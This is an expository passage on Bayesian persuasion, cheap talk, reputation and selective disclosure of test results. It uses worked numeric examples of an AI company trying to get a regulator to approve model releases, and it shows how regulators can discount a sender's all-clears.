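So far the company has known the regulator's cost of blocking exactly. Usually it has only a rough idea, so the chance of a release rises gradually as the expected harm falls. *Censorship as optimal persuasion* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2022) shows that upper censorship is still the best rule for every possible mix of dangers if the sender's payoff is S-shaped, rising faster and faster at first, then more and more slowly, as the audience's estimate improves. For any other shape, a different rule does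 better for some mix of dangers. When the sender only wants acceptance, an S-shape means that the audience's private standard has one most likely value, with other values less likely the further they are from it.

The uncertainty gives the sender a reason to describe the worst dangers exactly. Suppose two kinds of model are equally common, one doing harm of 5 and the other 20, and the company can't include either in its all-clear. The regulator's loss from blocking is 2 with a probability of 90% and 6 with a probability of 10%. If the company gives the same alarm for both kinds, the regulator expects a harm of 12.5 and always blocks. If the company states the exact harm, the regulator allows the milder kind one time in ten.

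Kolotilin and colleagues also found that the sender reveals less when the audience becomes more willing to accept. The sender also reveals less when it cares less about the audience's welfare, though this result needs a somewhat stronger condition on the audience's standards. They apply these results to a government that decides which news outlets to permit. Each outlet approves of the government if the government's performance is above the outlet's own standard, and criticises it otherwise. The government bans the outlets with the highest standards, and bans more of them after public opinion shifts in its favour.

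The same thing happens in the four-level example. If every release is worth 1 to the company and the regulator's cost of blocking doubles from 2 to 4, the share of serious cases that get the all-clear rises from 22% to 92%. The safe models now supply twice as much slack, and the minor cases use very little of it.

An audience may also contain two groups with different standards, such as cautious hospitals and tolerant hobbyists. Kolotilin's 2018 paper shows that the sender may then do best by sending one message for all the best states and another for all the worst, and reporting only the middle states exactly.

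When danger comes in steps, the company may want to hide only part of a step, such as 22% of the serious cases. *On Monotone Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk, 2025) compares the best rule of any kind with the best rule that respects the order of the states. With an S-shaped payoff and separate steps, the best ordered rule is upper censorship, but the best rule of any kind may require the sender to randomise.

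The regulator's average loss would fall from 2 to 1.4 if it could make the company treat all models of the same severity alike. The company would have enough slack to hide all the minor cases but not all the serious ones, so it would clear 800 models and leave half its slack unused. It couldn't hide the catastrophic models either, because clearing all 50 would use 9,900 units. However, the company must not define the categories. Otherwise, it could treat the six catastrophic models whose danger shows only in tasks lasting several days as a separate category and clear all of them.

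### Audiences that give more weight to the worst outcomes

A regulator may care more about rare disasters than about the average outcome. Chen (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver*, gives the example of a regulator evaluating a model release. The receiver in Chen's model uses Conditional Value-at-Risk, a measure from finance that averages over some worst share of the outcomes. If that share is half, the regulator compares the average harm in the worse half of the possible outcomes with the loss from blocking the release.

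With two states, this regulator behaves like an ordinary one with a lower action threshold. In the running example, looking only at the worse half lowers the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, and the false all-clear rate falls from 26% to 12%.

In the four-level example, each safe model now supplies 1 unit of slack instead of 2. If every release is worth 1 to the company, it can hide 150 of the 200 minor cases and none of the others. If a catastrophic model is worth 100, the company hides three of them instead of six. So a regulator that looks only at the worse half leaves fewer cases hidden, but a company with enough to gain still hides the catastrophic ones first. A catastrophic model now comes first if it is worth 50 ordinary releases, down from 66, because a minor case takes up 4 units of slack instead of 3, while a catastrophic one takes up about as much as before.

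A regulator that wants the company to flag catastrophes therefore has to weigh them more heavily than other harms, rather than becoming more cautious about everything. Suppose it goes back to judging by the average but counts a catastrophe as 2,000 instead of 200. Clearing a catastrophic model then uses 1,998 units of slack. Even if clearing it is worth 100 to the company, it gives the least value per unit of slack of the three dangers, so the company hides minor and serious cases instead.

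Chen's main point is that merging all-clears can fail when the audience judges by the worst outcomes. Suppose a regulator blocks models only if the average harm in the worse half of outcomes exceeds 2, its loss from blocking. It accepts an all-clear that covers 80% safe models and 20% with a harm of 5, because that average is exactly 2. It also accepts one that covers only models with a harm of 1.5. If the company merges the two in equal parts, the worse half contains all the models with a harm of 5 and otherwise only models with a harm of 1.5. Its average harm is then 2.2, so the regulator blocks them all. A regulator that judged by the overall average would accept the merged all-clear, since that average is only 1.25.

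The company may therefore want several all-clears. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) gives an example with four equally likely states. The audience accepts only if it is at least two-thirds sure of a single one of the first three states. The sender reports each of these three states truthfully, and in the fourth it picks one of the three reports at random. Whichever report the audience hears, it is 75% sure that the report is true, so it accepts every time and never learns that the fourth state has occurred. With only two messages, the sender would succeed at most three times in eight. The paper also proves that no sender can get an expected-value audience to accept every time if that audience would refuse by default.

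With all-clears, the three acceptable states could be three harmless explanations for a strange test result, and the fourth could be a real danger. A regulator that wants a specific explanation could then get one every time, even when the danger is real.

### Coarse grades

A grade such as "low risk" is an all-clear that covers several levels of danger. In the four-level example, a company that gains equally from every release could put 600 safe models, 200 minor cases and 33 serious ones under "low risk". It would lose from splitting the grade, because if it reported the minor cases separately, the regulator would expect a harm of 5 from each and block them.

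A coarse grade can help the sender even if the audience knows exactly what it covers. In Kamenica's account, a school may improve its students' job prospects by giving only coarse grades, provided it makes public how it assigns them. Kolotilin cites evidence that some schools report every grade and the student's class rank, while others release no transcripts. In his model, reporting everything is best for the school only if it would rather distinguish between any two kinds of student than group them together.

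A sender with no bias may also use coarse grades. If the regulator can only block or allow a model, two grades give it all the information it needs, and a company that shared the regulator's aims would use two. Bias changes where the company draws the line between them. When harm is spread evenly between 0 and 10 and blocking is as bad as a harm of 2, an unbiased sender puts the limit of "low risk" at 2, and a reassurance-biased sender puts it at 4. Asking for the worst case that qualifies as "low risk" is therefore more useful than counting the grades. If the audience would refuse that case on its own, the grade hides information that matters to the decision.

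This kind of concealment can still benefit the audience. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, model a regulator that knows from stress tests how strong each bank is and must decide how much to publish. Publishing can prevent the banks from sharing risks, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose ten banks know that one of them will need 10 next month, but not which one. They can each pay 1 into a common fund. If the regulator announces which bank it is, the other nine have no reason to pay, and the tenth fails.

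Total silence can also be harmful, because in some cases banks can share risks only if the regulator discloses something. An earlier working paper by Goldstein and Leitner found that it was best to disclose nothing in normal times and partial information in bad times. In the 2018 version, the best policy can be full disclosure, no disclosure, a single cutoff, several cutoffs or a rule that does not follow the order of the banks' strength, depending on the conditions. A grade that skips some middling cases is therefore not enough to show that the sender is biased, although a company with a very valuable dangerous model would also produce one.

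A sender can use the bank regulator's excuse only if its silence protects something the audience values. A company that uses this excuse should be able to say what would be lost if it split its "low risk" grade in two. If the only loss would be some of its releases, the grade serves the company. A sender with many grades can still conceal information, as in Anunrojwong and colleagues' example, where the sender used three precise reports and concealed the fourth state completely.

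## All-clears from a sender that may break its own rule

So far we have assumed that the company keeps to the rule it announced and that the regulator can rely on this. But most companies write their conclusions after seeing the results, and nothing forces them to follow the rule.

### When "it is safe" costs nothing to say

Suppose the company can offer the regulator only cheap talk. If the regulator allowed every model that the company called safe, the company would call all 90 models safe. The regulator can work this out, so it keeps its probability of danger at 0.3 after hearing the statement and blocks all 90.

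More careful wording would not help the company. Whatever messages it uses, the regulator's estimates after reading them must average 0.3, so at least one message leaves the estimate at 0.3 or higher and leads to a block. If some other message led to a release, the company would always send that one instead. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a set of MIT lecture notes, gives this as a standard case in which cheap talk conveys nothing, because the sender always wants the same one of two actions.

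The regulator's average loss is 1, the same as under the company's best rule, but the company goes from releasing 78% of models to releasing none. A reassurance-biased company therefore has a selfish reason to want a rule it can't break.

Cheap talk can convey something when the two sides partly agree. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the sender then divides the possible states into ranges and reports only which range the truth is in. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and the regulator wants restrictions exactly as strict as the danger, while the company wants them 0.5 lower. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the restrictions and what it wants. The company can credibly convey at most whether the danger is below 5.3, between 5.3 and 8.7, or above 8.7. The regulator responds with restrictions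 of 2.7, 7 or 9.3, the middle of each range. At a danger of 5.3 the company would like restrictions of 4.8, which is equally far from 2.7 and 7, so it has no reason to report the wrong range on either side of that boundary.

The most reassuring of the three reports is also the vaguest. As the gap between the two sides widens, the number of ranges falls, and at a gap of 2.5 the company can convey nothing. A company that wants the release however dangerous the model is lacks even this partial agreement with the other side.

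Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) studied senders of this kind, who care only about what the audience does, in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*. Such a sender must get the same payoff from every message it uses, since it would drop any message that gave it less. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one of which is good, with equal odds for each. The think tank gets 2 if the second reform passes, 1 if the first does and 0 if neither does, and the lawmaker passes a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is good. The think tank always recommends the second reform when it is good, and also recommends it a third of the time when it is bad. The lawmaker is then 75% sure that the recommended second reform is good, and he follows that recommendation half the time. Both recommendations therefore give the think tank an average of 1, so it gains nothing by switching between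 them. By making its favourite advice less convincing, it gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get by staying silent. If it could commit in advance to a rule for choosing recommendations, it would get 5/3.

The think tank can do this because its second-best outcome is better than nothing. The company has no such outcome, because an alarm gets it 0. On the graph of the company's payoff, a sender without commitment can join two points only if they are at the same height. Any level line over the prior of 0.3 must have its right end at or beyond 0.3, where the company's payoff is zero, so the whole line is at height zero.

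A company with several products can sometimes make credible comparisons. Wolitzky describes a seller who wants to sell either of two goods and doesn't care which. If she tells the buyer which good he would like better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. An AI company could similarly say which of two models is safer. But Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because a seller with even a slight preference between the goods would seem to have reason to recommend the one she prefers, even if the buyer would like the other better.

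### When management sometimes overrides the rule

Many senders have a testing procedure that usually holds but that management can override. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) model this with x, the sender's credibility. The sender announces a rule. With probability x the message follows the rule, and with probability 1 − x the sender looks at the truth and picks any message it likes. The audience sees the message but not whether it followed the rule. If x = 1 the sender is committed to the rule, and if x = 0 its messages are cheap talk.

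In the running example, management always picks the all-clear when it overrides the rule. If the rule itself clears a share r of dangerous models, the share that gets the all-clear by one route or the other is

xr + (1 − x).

The regulator accepts the all-clear only if this is at most q = 7/27, the highest false all-clear rate it will tolerate. The company can make up for the overrides by announcing a stricter rule, which lowers r, but r can't go below zero. So the all-clear works only if 1 − x is at most 7/27, or about 0.26, which means x must be at least about 0.74.

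| Credibility (x) | Dangerous models the rule clears | Dangerous models that get the all-clear | Models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 26% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 7% | 26% | 78% |
| 0.741 | 0% | 26% | 78% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The company is no worse off as its credibility falls to 0.74. At that point its announced rule is perfect, and every false all-clear comes from an override. An outsider who checked only the written procedure would find nothing wrong, although the all-clear is no more informative than when the procedure let a quarter of dangerous models through. Below 0.74 the regulator blocks everything, because even with a perfect rule it would put the probability of danger after an all-clear above 0.1.

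The critical value is 1 − q, so the audiences that need the strongest evidence also need the most reliable sender. A regulator with a threshold of 0.01 accepts the all-clear only if x is at least 0.976. It would not accept an all-clear for any model from a company that overrides its testers one time in 40.

Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust. They proved that one must happen, for some prior and some level of credibility, whenever commitment is worth anything to the sender. It rarely happens at x = 1, where the first small doubt about the sender enters. It can happen there only if the audience must rule out some state completely before it does what the sender wants most. An earlier version of *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin 2019) gives the example of a firm that makes a very large investment only if it is certain that the economy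 is good. A politician who wants this investment loses it as soon as there is any chance that she can influence the central bank's report. A regulator that had to be certain of safety would likewise reject every all-clear from a company that might override its own rule, however rarely.

These results assume the regulator knows x. Suppose it believes the company never overrides its rule, when in fact the company does so one time in five. If the company announces the rule that clears 26% of dangerous models, 41% of them get the all-clear. The regulator allows all these releases, and its average loss rises to 1.4, more than if it had ignored the company.

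Management's overrides do harm only when the model is dangerous, since a safe model would have got the all-clear anyway. If management never interferes with a good result, overrides on only 7.8% of all models bring the company to the critical point, because they all fall on the 30% that are dangerous. The 2019 version allows credibility to differ between states and shows that a sender addressing a large public gains most from an institution that resists pressure in bad states. If the sender could spend resources to choose its institution, it would choose one that is immune to influence in the worst states and open to influence in the others.

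### When lower credibility helps the audience

In the running example, the regulator's average loss is 1 at every level of credibility. Lipnowski and colleagues found that in other cases the audience is better off with a less credible sender, a result they call productive mistrust.

In their example, a head of state wants a firm to invest in her country and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment if it is at least 75% sure the economy is good, makes none if it is at least 75% sure the economy is bad, and otherwise makes a small one. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns 3/4 in a good economy and loses 1/4 in a bad one. The leader values a large investment at 2 and a small one at 1.

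If the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a vague report. The report is favourable 75% of the time when the economy is good and 25% of the time when it is bad. After a favourable report, the firm is 75% sure of a good economy and makes the large investment. After an unfavourable one, it is 25% sure, just enough for it to make a small investment. The leader gets 1.5 on average, and the firm earns 1/4, the same as with no report.

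Suppose the bank is independent only two times in three. A vague report would no longer persuade the firm to make a large investment, so the leader commissions a fully accurate one. Because she sometimes interferes, a favourable report makes the firm exactly 75% sure that the economy is good. An unfavourable report can come only from an independent bank and proves that the economy is bad, so the firm invests nothing. The leader's average falls to 4/3 and the firm's profit rises to 1/3. If the bank were any less independent, the leader could not get a large investment, and the firm's profit would return to 1/4.

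Under full independence, the leader's unfavourable report kept the firm from learning that the economy was definitely bad, so the firm still invested a little. The firm gains because distrust forces the leader to stop hiding this. Lipnowski and colleagues showed that, apart from some borderline cases, productive mistrust can occur whenever a fully credible sender would want bad news to be vague in this way. The audience gains only for some priors and levels of credibility.

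In the running example, the regulator can't learn more from the company's alarms by distrusting it, because the alarms are already always right. Distrust might help if the regulator could also allow a limited release to a few customers. The company would then want its alarms to be weak enough that the regulator might still choose a limited release, and a regulator that doubted the company a little could end up with clearer alarms.

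### Is the sender honest or biased?

The regulator may be unsure what kind of company it is dealing with, rather than how often a given company breaks its rule. Suppose it thinks the company is either honest, with probability h, and always reports the truth, or biased, and calls every model safe. A dangerous model then gets the all-clear with probability 1 − h, so the regulator accepts the all-clear only if h is at least 0.74. The calculation is the same as for overrides with a perfect rule.

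Here the regulator does gain from trust above that level, because an honest company does not use the extra room to clear more dangerous models. The regulator's average loss is 1 at h = 0.74, 0.57 at h = 0.9, and 0.3 if it is sure the company is honest.

The regulator can't tell from a company's announced safety procedure whether the company will follow it, because a company that plans to ignore the procedure can announce the same one. Lipnowski and colleagues also considered a sender that knows, before it announces its rule, whether it will be able to override the rule. This knowledge doesn't change the highest payoff the sender can get.

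The regulator can learn more from the company's record, but the all-clears in it can be surprisingly uninformative. Suppose the regulator later finds out whether each model was safe. If the company cleared a model that turns out to be safe, the regulator should not trust the company any more than before, because a biased company would have cleared it too. If a cleared model turns out to be dangerous, the regulator knows that the company is biased. Only an alarm can raise the regulator's trust, and in this simple case a single alarm proves the company honest. A biased company that thinks ahead therefore has a reason to sound some alarms.

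### When the audience sees only how often the sender gives an all-clear

Outsiders often can't see how a company reached each conclusion, but they can count the conclusions. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, ask what a sender can achieve if the audience sees only how often it sends each message overall. The sender can break its announced rule as long as those frequencies stay the same. Lin and Liu call a rule credible if the sender can't gain by breaking it in this way.

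Suppose a company has announced the best rule from the running example, under which it clears 70 of 90 models, seven of them dangerous. It can't clear all 90, because the regulator would notice. It could clear a dangerous model in place of a safe one, but if every release is worth the same, it gains nothing. Lin and Liu show that every rule is credible for a sender whose gain does not depend on the state. Such a company could get 78% of its models released by publishing only its count of all-clears.

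Their used-car example shows that this result is fragile. Out of 100 cars, 30 are good, and a buyer wants a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The seller gets 2 for any car she sells, while an unsold good car is worth 1 to her and an unsold bad car is worth nothing. If she could commit to a rule, she would pass all 30 good cars and 30 bad ones. But if the buyer sees only that 60 cars passed, the seller does better by passing 60 bad cars and keeping the good ones. She could gain from a similar swap under any rule that gets some cars sold and others rejected, so buyers learn nothing useful and no cars are sold.

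The AI company is in the same position if a dangerous model is worth even slightly more to it than a safe one, for instance because the dangerous models are more capable. It could clear all 27 dangerous models and 43 safe ones, and the total would still be 70. The regulator would then put the chance that a cleared model is dangerous at 39%. Because the regulator can foresee this swap, it ignores the all-clear from the start.

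Communication is still possible if the sender gains more in the cases where the audience also gains more. In Lin and Liu's other example, a school gets 2 when an employer hires a good student and 1 when it hires a weak one. The school doesn't want to swap a good student for a weak one, so it can do as well as it would with full commitment. Lin and Liu prove that this holds whenever the audience has two choices and its interests line up with the sender's in this way. An AI company that would have to pay for part of the harm might be in the school's position.

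Counting also needs many cases and a known rate of danger. Lin and Liu assume a very large number of cases, and show that their results hold approximately for a large finite number. A company that submits three models a year and follows the best rule would clear all three about 47% of the time, so clearing all three would be little evidence that it had broken the rule. If half of the 90 models were dangerous instead of 30%, 70 all-clears would have to include at least 25 dangerous models.

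Brokerages provide some evidence on counting. According to a 2017 draft of Best and Quigley's *Persuasion for the Long Run*, from 2002 a US industry body made brokerages publish the distribution of their recommendations. "Buy" recommendations fell from 60% of the total to 42%, and share prices responded more strongly to the ones that remained. One would expect this if clients had discounted the recommendations before, but the timing doesn't prove that the rule caused the fall.

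### Reputation in place of a binding rule

A company that expects to submit more models also has reason to tell the truth because it wants the regulator to believe it next time. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an agent whose motives are uncertain and who becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. The theory also covers situations in which such an agent benefits from exploiting its reputation.

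Best and Quigley study a sender who faces one audience after another. Each audience cares only about its own decision, and the only punishment available is disbelief. In the running example, a regulator that discovers a false all-clear disbelieves the company for a while and blocks whatever it submits. A false all-clear gains the company one release, so deterring it requires an expected punishment of at least one lost release.

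If the regulator always finds out the truth afterwards, an honest company is never punished and gets its safe models released, which are 70% of the total. It can't reach the 78% it would get with commitment, because that would require clearing some dangerous models and flagging others that look the same. If the punishment is too small to cancel the gain from a false all-clear, the company will clear every dangerous model, and if the punishment cancels the gain, the company has no reason to clear any of them.

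Mistakes in the feedback make this worse. Suppose the regulator's later finding is wrong one time in ten. Because a tenth of dangerous models then escape detection, the punishment has to take away the equivalent of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, releases. A tenth of safe models also trigger the punishment, so an honest company gets the equivalent of 62% of its models released instead of 70%. The regulator is worse off too, because it blocks safe models while it is ignoring the company.

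Best and Quigley concluded that a patient sender can match what it would get by committing to a rule only if the audience always learns the truth and the best rule involves no randomising. A declared gap in the tests, such as not covering tasks that last several days, can take the place of randomising, which makes the second condition easier to meet. If the regulator can later tell which kind of danger appeared, it needs to punish the company only for the kinds that the tests should have caught.

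They also describe a way to avoid both conditions. A third party keeps the record and publishes only a rating, good or bad. It checks a long run of past statements against what happened, and a failed check turns the rating bad for a fixed time. The audience doesn't know when the next check will come, so it can judge the sender only by the sender's average behaviour. This lets the sender clear some share of dangerous models without being punished for each one. Best and Quigley (2024), in the published version of *Persuasion for the Long Run*, found that a record of coarse summaries can support any communication that the sender prefers to one-off cheap talk, without costly punishment. But the scheme helps the sender most. In the running example, it would restore the 78% and return the regulator to an average loss of 1.

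Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, find that reputation can replace legal commitment for an institution that makes regular public announcements, as far as the sender's payoff is concerned. This holds if the sender is almost perfectly patient and the audience thinks the sender might be any of a rich set of types that mechanically follow some rule. A company could then build a reputation for partial honesty, such as clearing only a quarter of dangerous models.

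A sender can also build a reputation for keeping promises. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies a patient player who announces what it intends to do and may or may not do it. When the other players face some uncertainty about its actions, it can secure a high payoff by becoming known as honest. A company that says it will hold back any model that fails a certain test is making this kind of announcement.

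### Rare and late harms

Reputation is a poor safeguard against false all-clears about dangers that are rarely discovered. Suppose the regulator imposes its harshest punishment, never believing the company again, once it discovers a false all-clear. An honest company gains 0.7 of a release per future model from being believed. If every false all-clear is discovered immediately, the company does better by being honest as long as it expects to submit at least 1.4 more models on average and doesn't know which will be the last. If only one in ten is discovered, it must expect to submit at least 14 more, and if only one in 100 is, at least 143 more.

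Delayed detection has a similar effect. If every false all-clear is discovered, but only after the company has submitted ten more models, it can clear all ten. Honesty is then in its interest only if it expects to submit about ten or more further models on average. A company that expects to leave the market or be sold sooner has little reason to worry about being caught.

The size of the temptation also matters. If one catastrophic model is worth 100 ordinary releases, a false all-clear for it takes 100 times as much to deter, and the company is again deterred only if it expects 143 more models, even if every false all-clear is discovered immediately. A company could be honest about its ordinary models for years and still find it worthwhile to sacrifice its reputation for that one, and the regulator could not predict this from the company's record.

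The absence of known harm also doesn't show that the company is honest. Suppose the regulator is 80% sure that it is, and that a dangerous model causes visible harm only one time in ten. An honest company would give the all-clear 70% of the time. A biased one would always give it, and 97% of its models would cause no visible harm. One all-clear with no harm afterwards lowers the regulator's confidence that the company is honest to 74%, which is just high enough for the regulator to accept the next all-clear. A second lowers it to 68%, and the regulator stops accepting the company's all-clears even though nobody has caught it in a lie.

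After the worst harms, the company or anyone who could punish it may no longer exist. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones in a relationship that can end permanently after any round. This possibility can distort the standard predictions about the value of a reputation, including in games about trust. The threat of not being believed next time deters a company only if it will have another model to submit and there will be a regulator to reject it. A large enough disaster could remove either, and a company that considered only its future releases would treat such a disaster as no worse than going out of business.

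## Tests that the sender chooses and reports selectively

A company's test results can persuade a regulator when its bare assurance cannot, as long as the company cannot fake results, even if it can withhold them. Drug trials meet this condition fairly well. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, note that firms falsify data less often than they hide or delay it, and usually face harsher penalties for falsifying it. They cite the drug maker GSK, which, according to legal filings, concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could induce suicidal thoughts in teenagers.

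### Why silence is bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box, and the law forbids false labels but does not require a label. Buyers conclude that a box with no label is empty, because a seller with any apples to report would have labelled it. They also conclude that a box marked "at least six" holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The seller therefore might as well state the true number on every box. Economists call this *unravelling*.

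In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can leave out facts about his product but cannot misstate them. The salesman can always prove how good the product is, so he never makes a report that leads the buyer to underestimate it. The buyer's estimates must also be right on average, so if none is too low, none is too high. The salesman therefore gains nothing by leaving facts out.

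Suppose the regulator in the running example, with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.1, knows that the company has run a perfectly accurate test. The company publishes every clean result and the regulator treats silence as proof of danger, so the regulator learns the truth about every model. Its average loss is 0.3, compared with 1 under the company's best all-clear. The regulator is much better off when the company can hide the result of an accurate test than when the company designs an inaccurate test and reports the result openly.

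Grossman chose a monopolist who will never meet the same customers again because such a seller has every reason to mislead them. He argues that a law requiring this seller to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying, as long as disclosure is free and buyers can check what is disclosed. When quality is too hard to check, a warranty can reveal it instead. Car buyers can't easily verify how well the manufacturer built a car, but they can tell when it breaks down, and they expect the worst if the seller offers less than a full warranty.

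Unravelling is less certain when the audience only says yes or no. Milgrom's buyer decides how much to buy, so slightly better news always brings a slightly larger sale. Once a regulator has decided to allow a release, the company gains nothing by proving more. In the earlier case, 26% of dangerous models show their danger only in tasks lasting several days. Suppose the company knows which kind of model it has. If it truthfully reports that the model passed every test lasting up to a day, the regulator puts the probability of danger at 0.1 and allows the release. A company with a safe model therefore has no reason to prove more, even though it could.

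The company gets 78% of its models released in this way, as many as under commitment, although it already knows the truth and has promised nothing. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) gives the general condition for matching the commitment result when the sender cares only about what the audience does. The best rule under commitment must need no randomising, and the sender must not gain by proving the exact state instead.

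### When the sender may have nothing to show

Unravelling also requires the audience to know that the sender has a result. If the regulator thinks there is only a 50% chance that the company ran the accurate test, the company may be silent because it has no result. The company is always silent if the model is dangerous, because it either has no result or hides it, and it is silent half the time if the model is safe. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore 2, which raises the odds of danger from 3/7 to 6/7 and the probability from 0.3 to 0.46.

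If the test is always accurate, silence divides the odds of danger by the chance that the company ran no test. For example, if the regulator starts with a 0.3 probability of danger and is 90% sure that the company ran a test, silence raises that probability to 0.81. Silence is weaker evidence of danger when the test is less accurate. If the test is right three times in four and there is a 50% chance that the company ran it, the probability rises only to 0.375.

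Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to publish information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing the firm's prospects. According to *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), Dye found that a sender with bad evidence can keep quiet and pass for a better one that has no evidence. In Grossman's example, suppose that half the sellers don't know how many apples their boxes hold and that every number up to 100 is equally likely. Buyers then expect about 41 apples in an unlabelled box, and any seller who knows that a box holds fewer leaves the label off.

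In the running example, a company can't get a release by staying silent, because the regulator blocks even at the prior of 0.3. Silence is a bigger problem when the regulator allows releases by default. Suppose the prior is 0.05, companies publish all their clean results, and the chance that a company ran the test is again 50%. Silence raises the probability of danger only to 0.095, so the regulator allows the release, even when the company knows the model is dangerous. If the chance of a test were above 53%, the regulator would treat silence as a reason to block. It could gain a lot from learning whether a test took place, even if it never saw the result.

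Silence is also less alarming when publishing results is expensive. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that senders then withhold results below some threshold. If a label cost as much as ten apples, sellers would leave it off boxes with fewer than 20 apples, and buyers would expect an unlabelled box to hold ten apples instead of none.

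Late reporting can also make a missing result hard to interpret. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only 40.9% of the trials required to report results to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019 did so within the year allowed. When most results are late, a missing one is weak evidence of harm, unless the late results are mostly unfavourable.

A sender can also choose when to publish. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* models tests of something that changes over time. If results carry dates, the sender publishes a bad one only once it is too old to lower the audience's opinion of the present state. Without dates, the sender sometimes saves a good result to publish later, when it will look recent. An admission about last year's version of a product should therefore not reassure anyone about this year's. An undated good result is probably old, since a sender with a recent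 one would usually want to prove that it was recent.

### Repeating a test in private until it passes

When the audience can see only some of the results, it should expect to see the best ones. Milgrom considered a salesman who has a known number of observations and a buyer who can take in only k of them. The salesman shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown.

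Suppose the company runs its three-in-four test five times and shows the regulator two clean results. It can do this whenever at least two of the five are clean, which happens for 37% of dangerous models and 98% of safe ones. The probability of danger therefore falls from 0.3 to 0.14, rather than to 0.045 as it would if the company had run only those two tests, so the regulator should block the release.

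Milgrom left open the case in which the audience doesn't know how many results there are. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) study a sender that runs its tests in private, shows whichever results it likes and has made no promise about either. The audience knows only how likely the sender is to be able to run one test, two tests and so on. They found that, under fairly general conditions, this sender can do just as well as one that can commit.

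In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer adopts it only if at least 75% sure that it is good. If the seller could commit in advance to a test and to reporting its result, it would choose a test that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones. A pass would then leave the customer exactly 75% sure. Now suppose the seller tests in private, with a 50% chance of being able to run only one test, a 25% chance of two, a 12.5% chance of three, and so on. If it repeated the same test as often as it could and showed any pass it got, half of all bad products would pass at least once. A pass would then make the customer only 67% sure, so the customer would refuse.

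The seller therefore uses a stricter test, which passes every good product and only 20% of bad ones. A reader who assumes that the seller ran it once will be 83% sure a product with a pass is good. But a bad product gets two chances a quarter of the time and more than two chances another quarter of the time. The chance of at least one pass is 20% with one test, 36% with two and 49% with three, and it averages 33% over all possible numbers of tests. The reader should therefore be only 75% sure, the same as under commitment.

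A seller that is likely to be able to run more tests must publish one that looks stricter. The table applies Arieli and Stewart's formulas to sellers that can run different numbers of tests on average.

| Average number of tests the seller can run | Bad products that pass a single test | Confidence a pass seems to justify | Bad products that get a pass in the end | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
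| 1 | 33% | 75% | 33% | 75% |
| 2 | 20% | 83% | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 9% | 92% | 33% | 75% |
| 10 | 5% | 95% | 33% | 75% |

If the AI company can run two tests on average, the same calculation gives a published test that clears 15% of dangerous models. An all-clear seems to lower the probability of danger to 6%, but the correct figure, which accounts for the repeated tests, is 10%. The regulator allows the release at either figure, but only because the company has made its test strict enough to allow for this correction. A company that expected the regulator to overlook the repeats would not make its test as strict.

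A reader who can guess the number of attempts can correct for selective reporting. If a test clears a share x of dangerous models, the chance that a dangerous model gets at least one clean result in n attempts is 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ. Suppose a test clears every safe model and 5% of dangerous ones. If the sender made one attempt, a clean result leaves a 2% probability of danger. With five attempts the probability is 9%, which the regulator would still accept, but with six it is just over 10%.

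In the product example, the result holds exactly only if the seller can always run at least one test. Under the best rule, every good product gets a pass, so a seller that could run no test would have no pass to show for a good product. If the customer accepted silence, sellers with failed tests would stay silent too. Similarly, if the AI company had a 10% chance of being unable to test at all, it would get 70% of its models released instead of 78%. A sender can match commitment despite a small chance of having no test when every kind of product sometimes gets the least favourable message.

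Arieli and Stewart also consider senders whose wishes depend on the truth. In one example, such a sender secretly uses one of its three tests to learn the state, then, if it can, shows the result of another test that points to the same answer. At face value, that result makes the true answer look only 42% likely. The correct figure is 67%, because the audience knows that the sender picked the result after learning the truth. A reader who knows how a sender selects its evidence may therefore have to trust that evidence more than its face value suggests, though this doesn't apply to a sender that always wants a release.

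### When hidden follow-up tests cost the sender

Dai and colleagues find a less favourable result for the sender in a similar setting. Their sender first runs a public test and must report its result. It can then run further tests in private and publish only those it likes, and the audience doesn't know how many it can run. The sender does worse than it could under commitment if both the audience is uncertain enough about that number and the sender could gain from showing a follow-up test after at least one result of its best public test.

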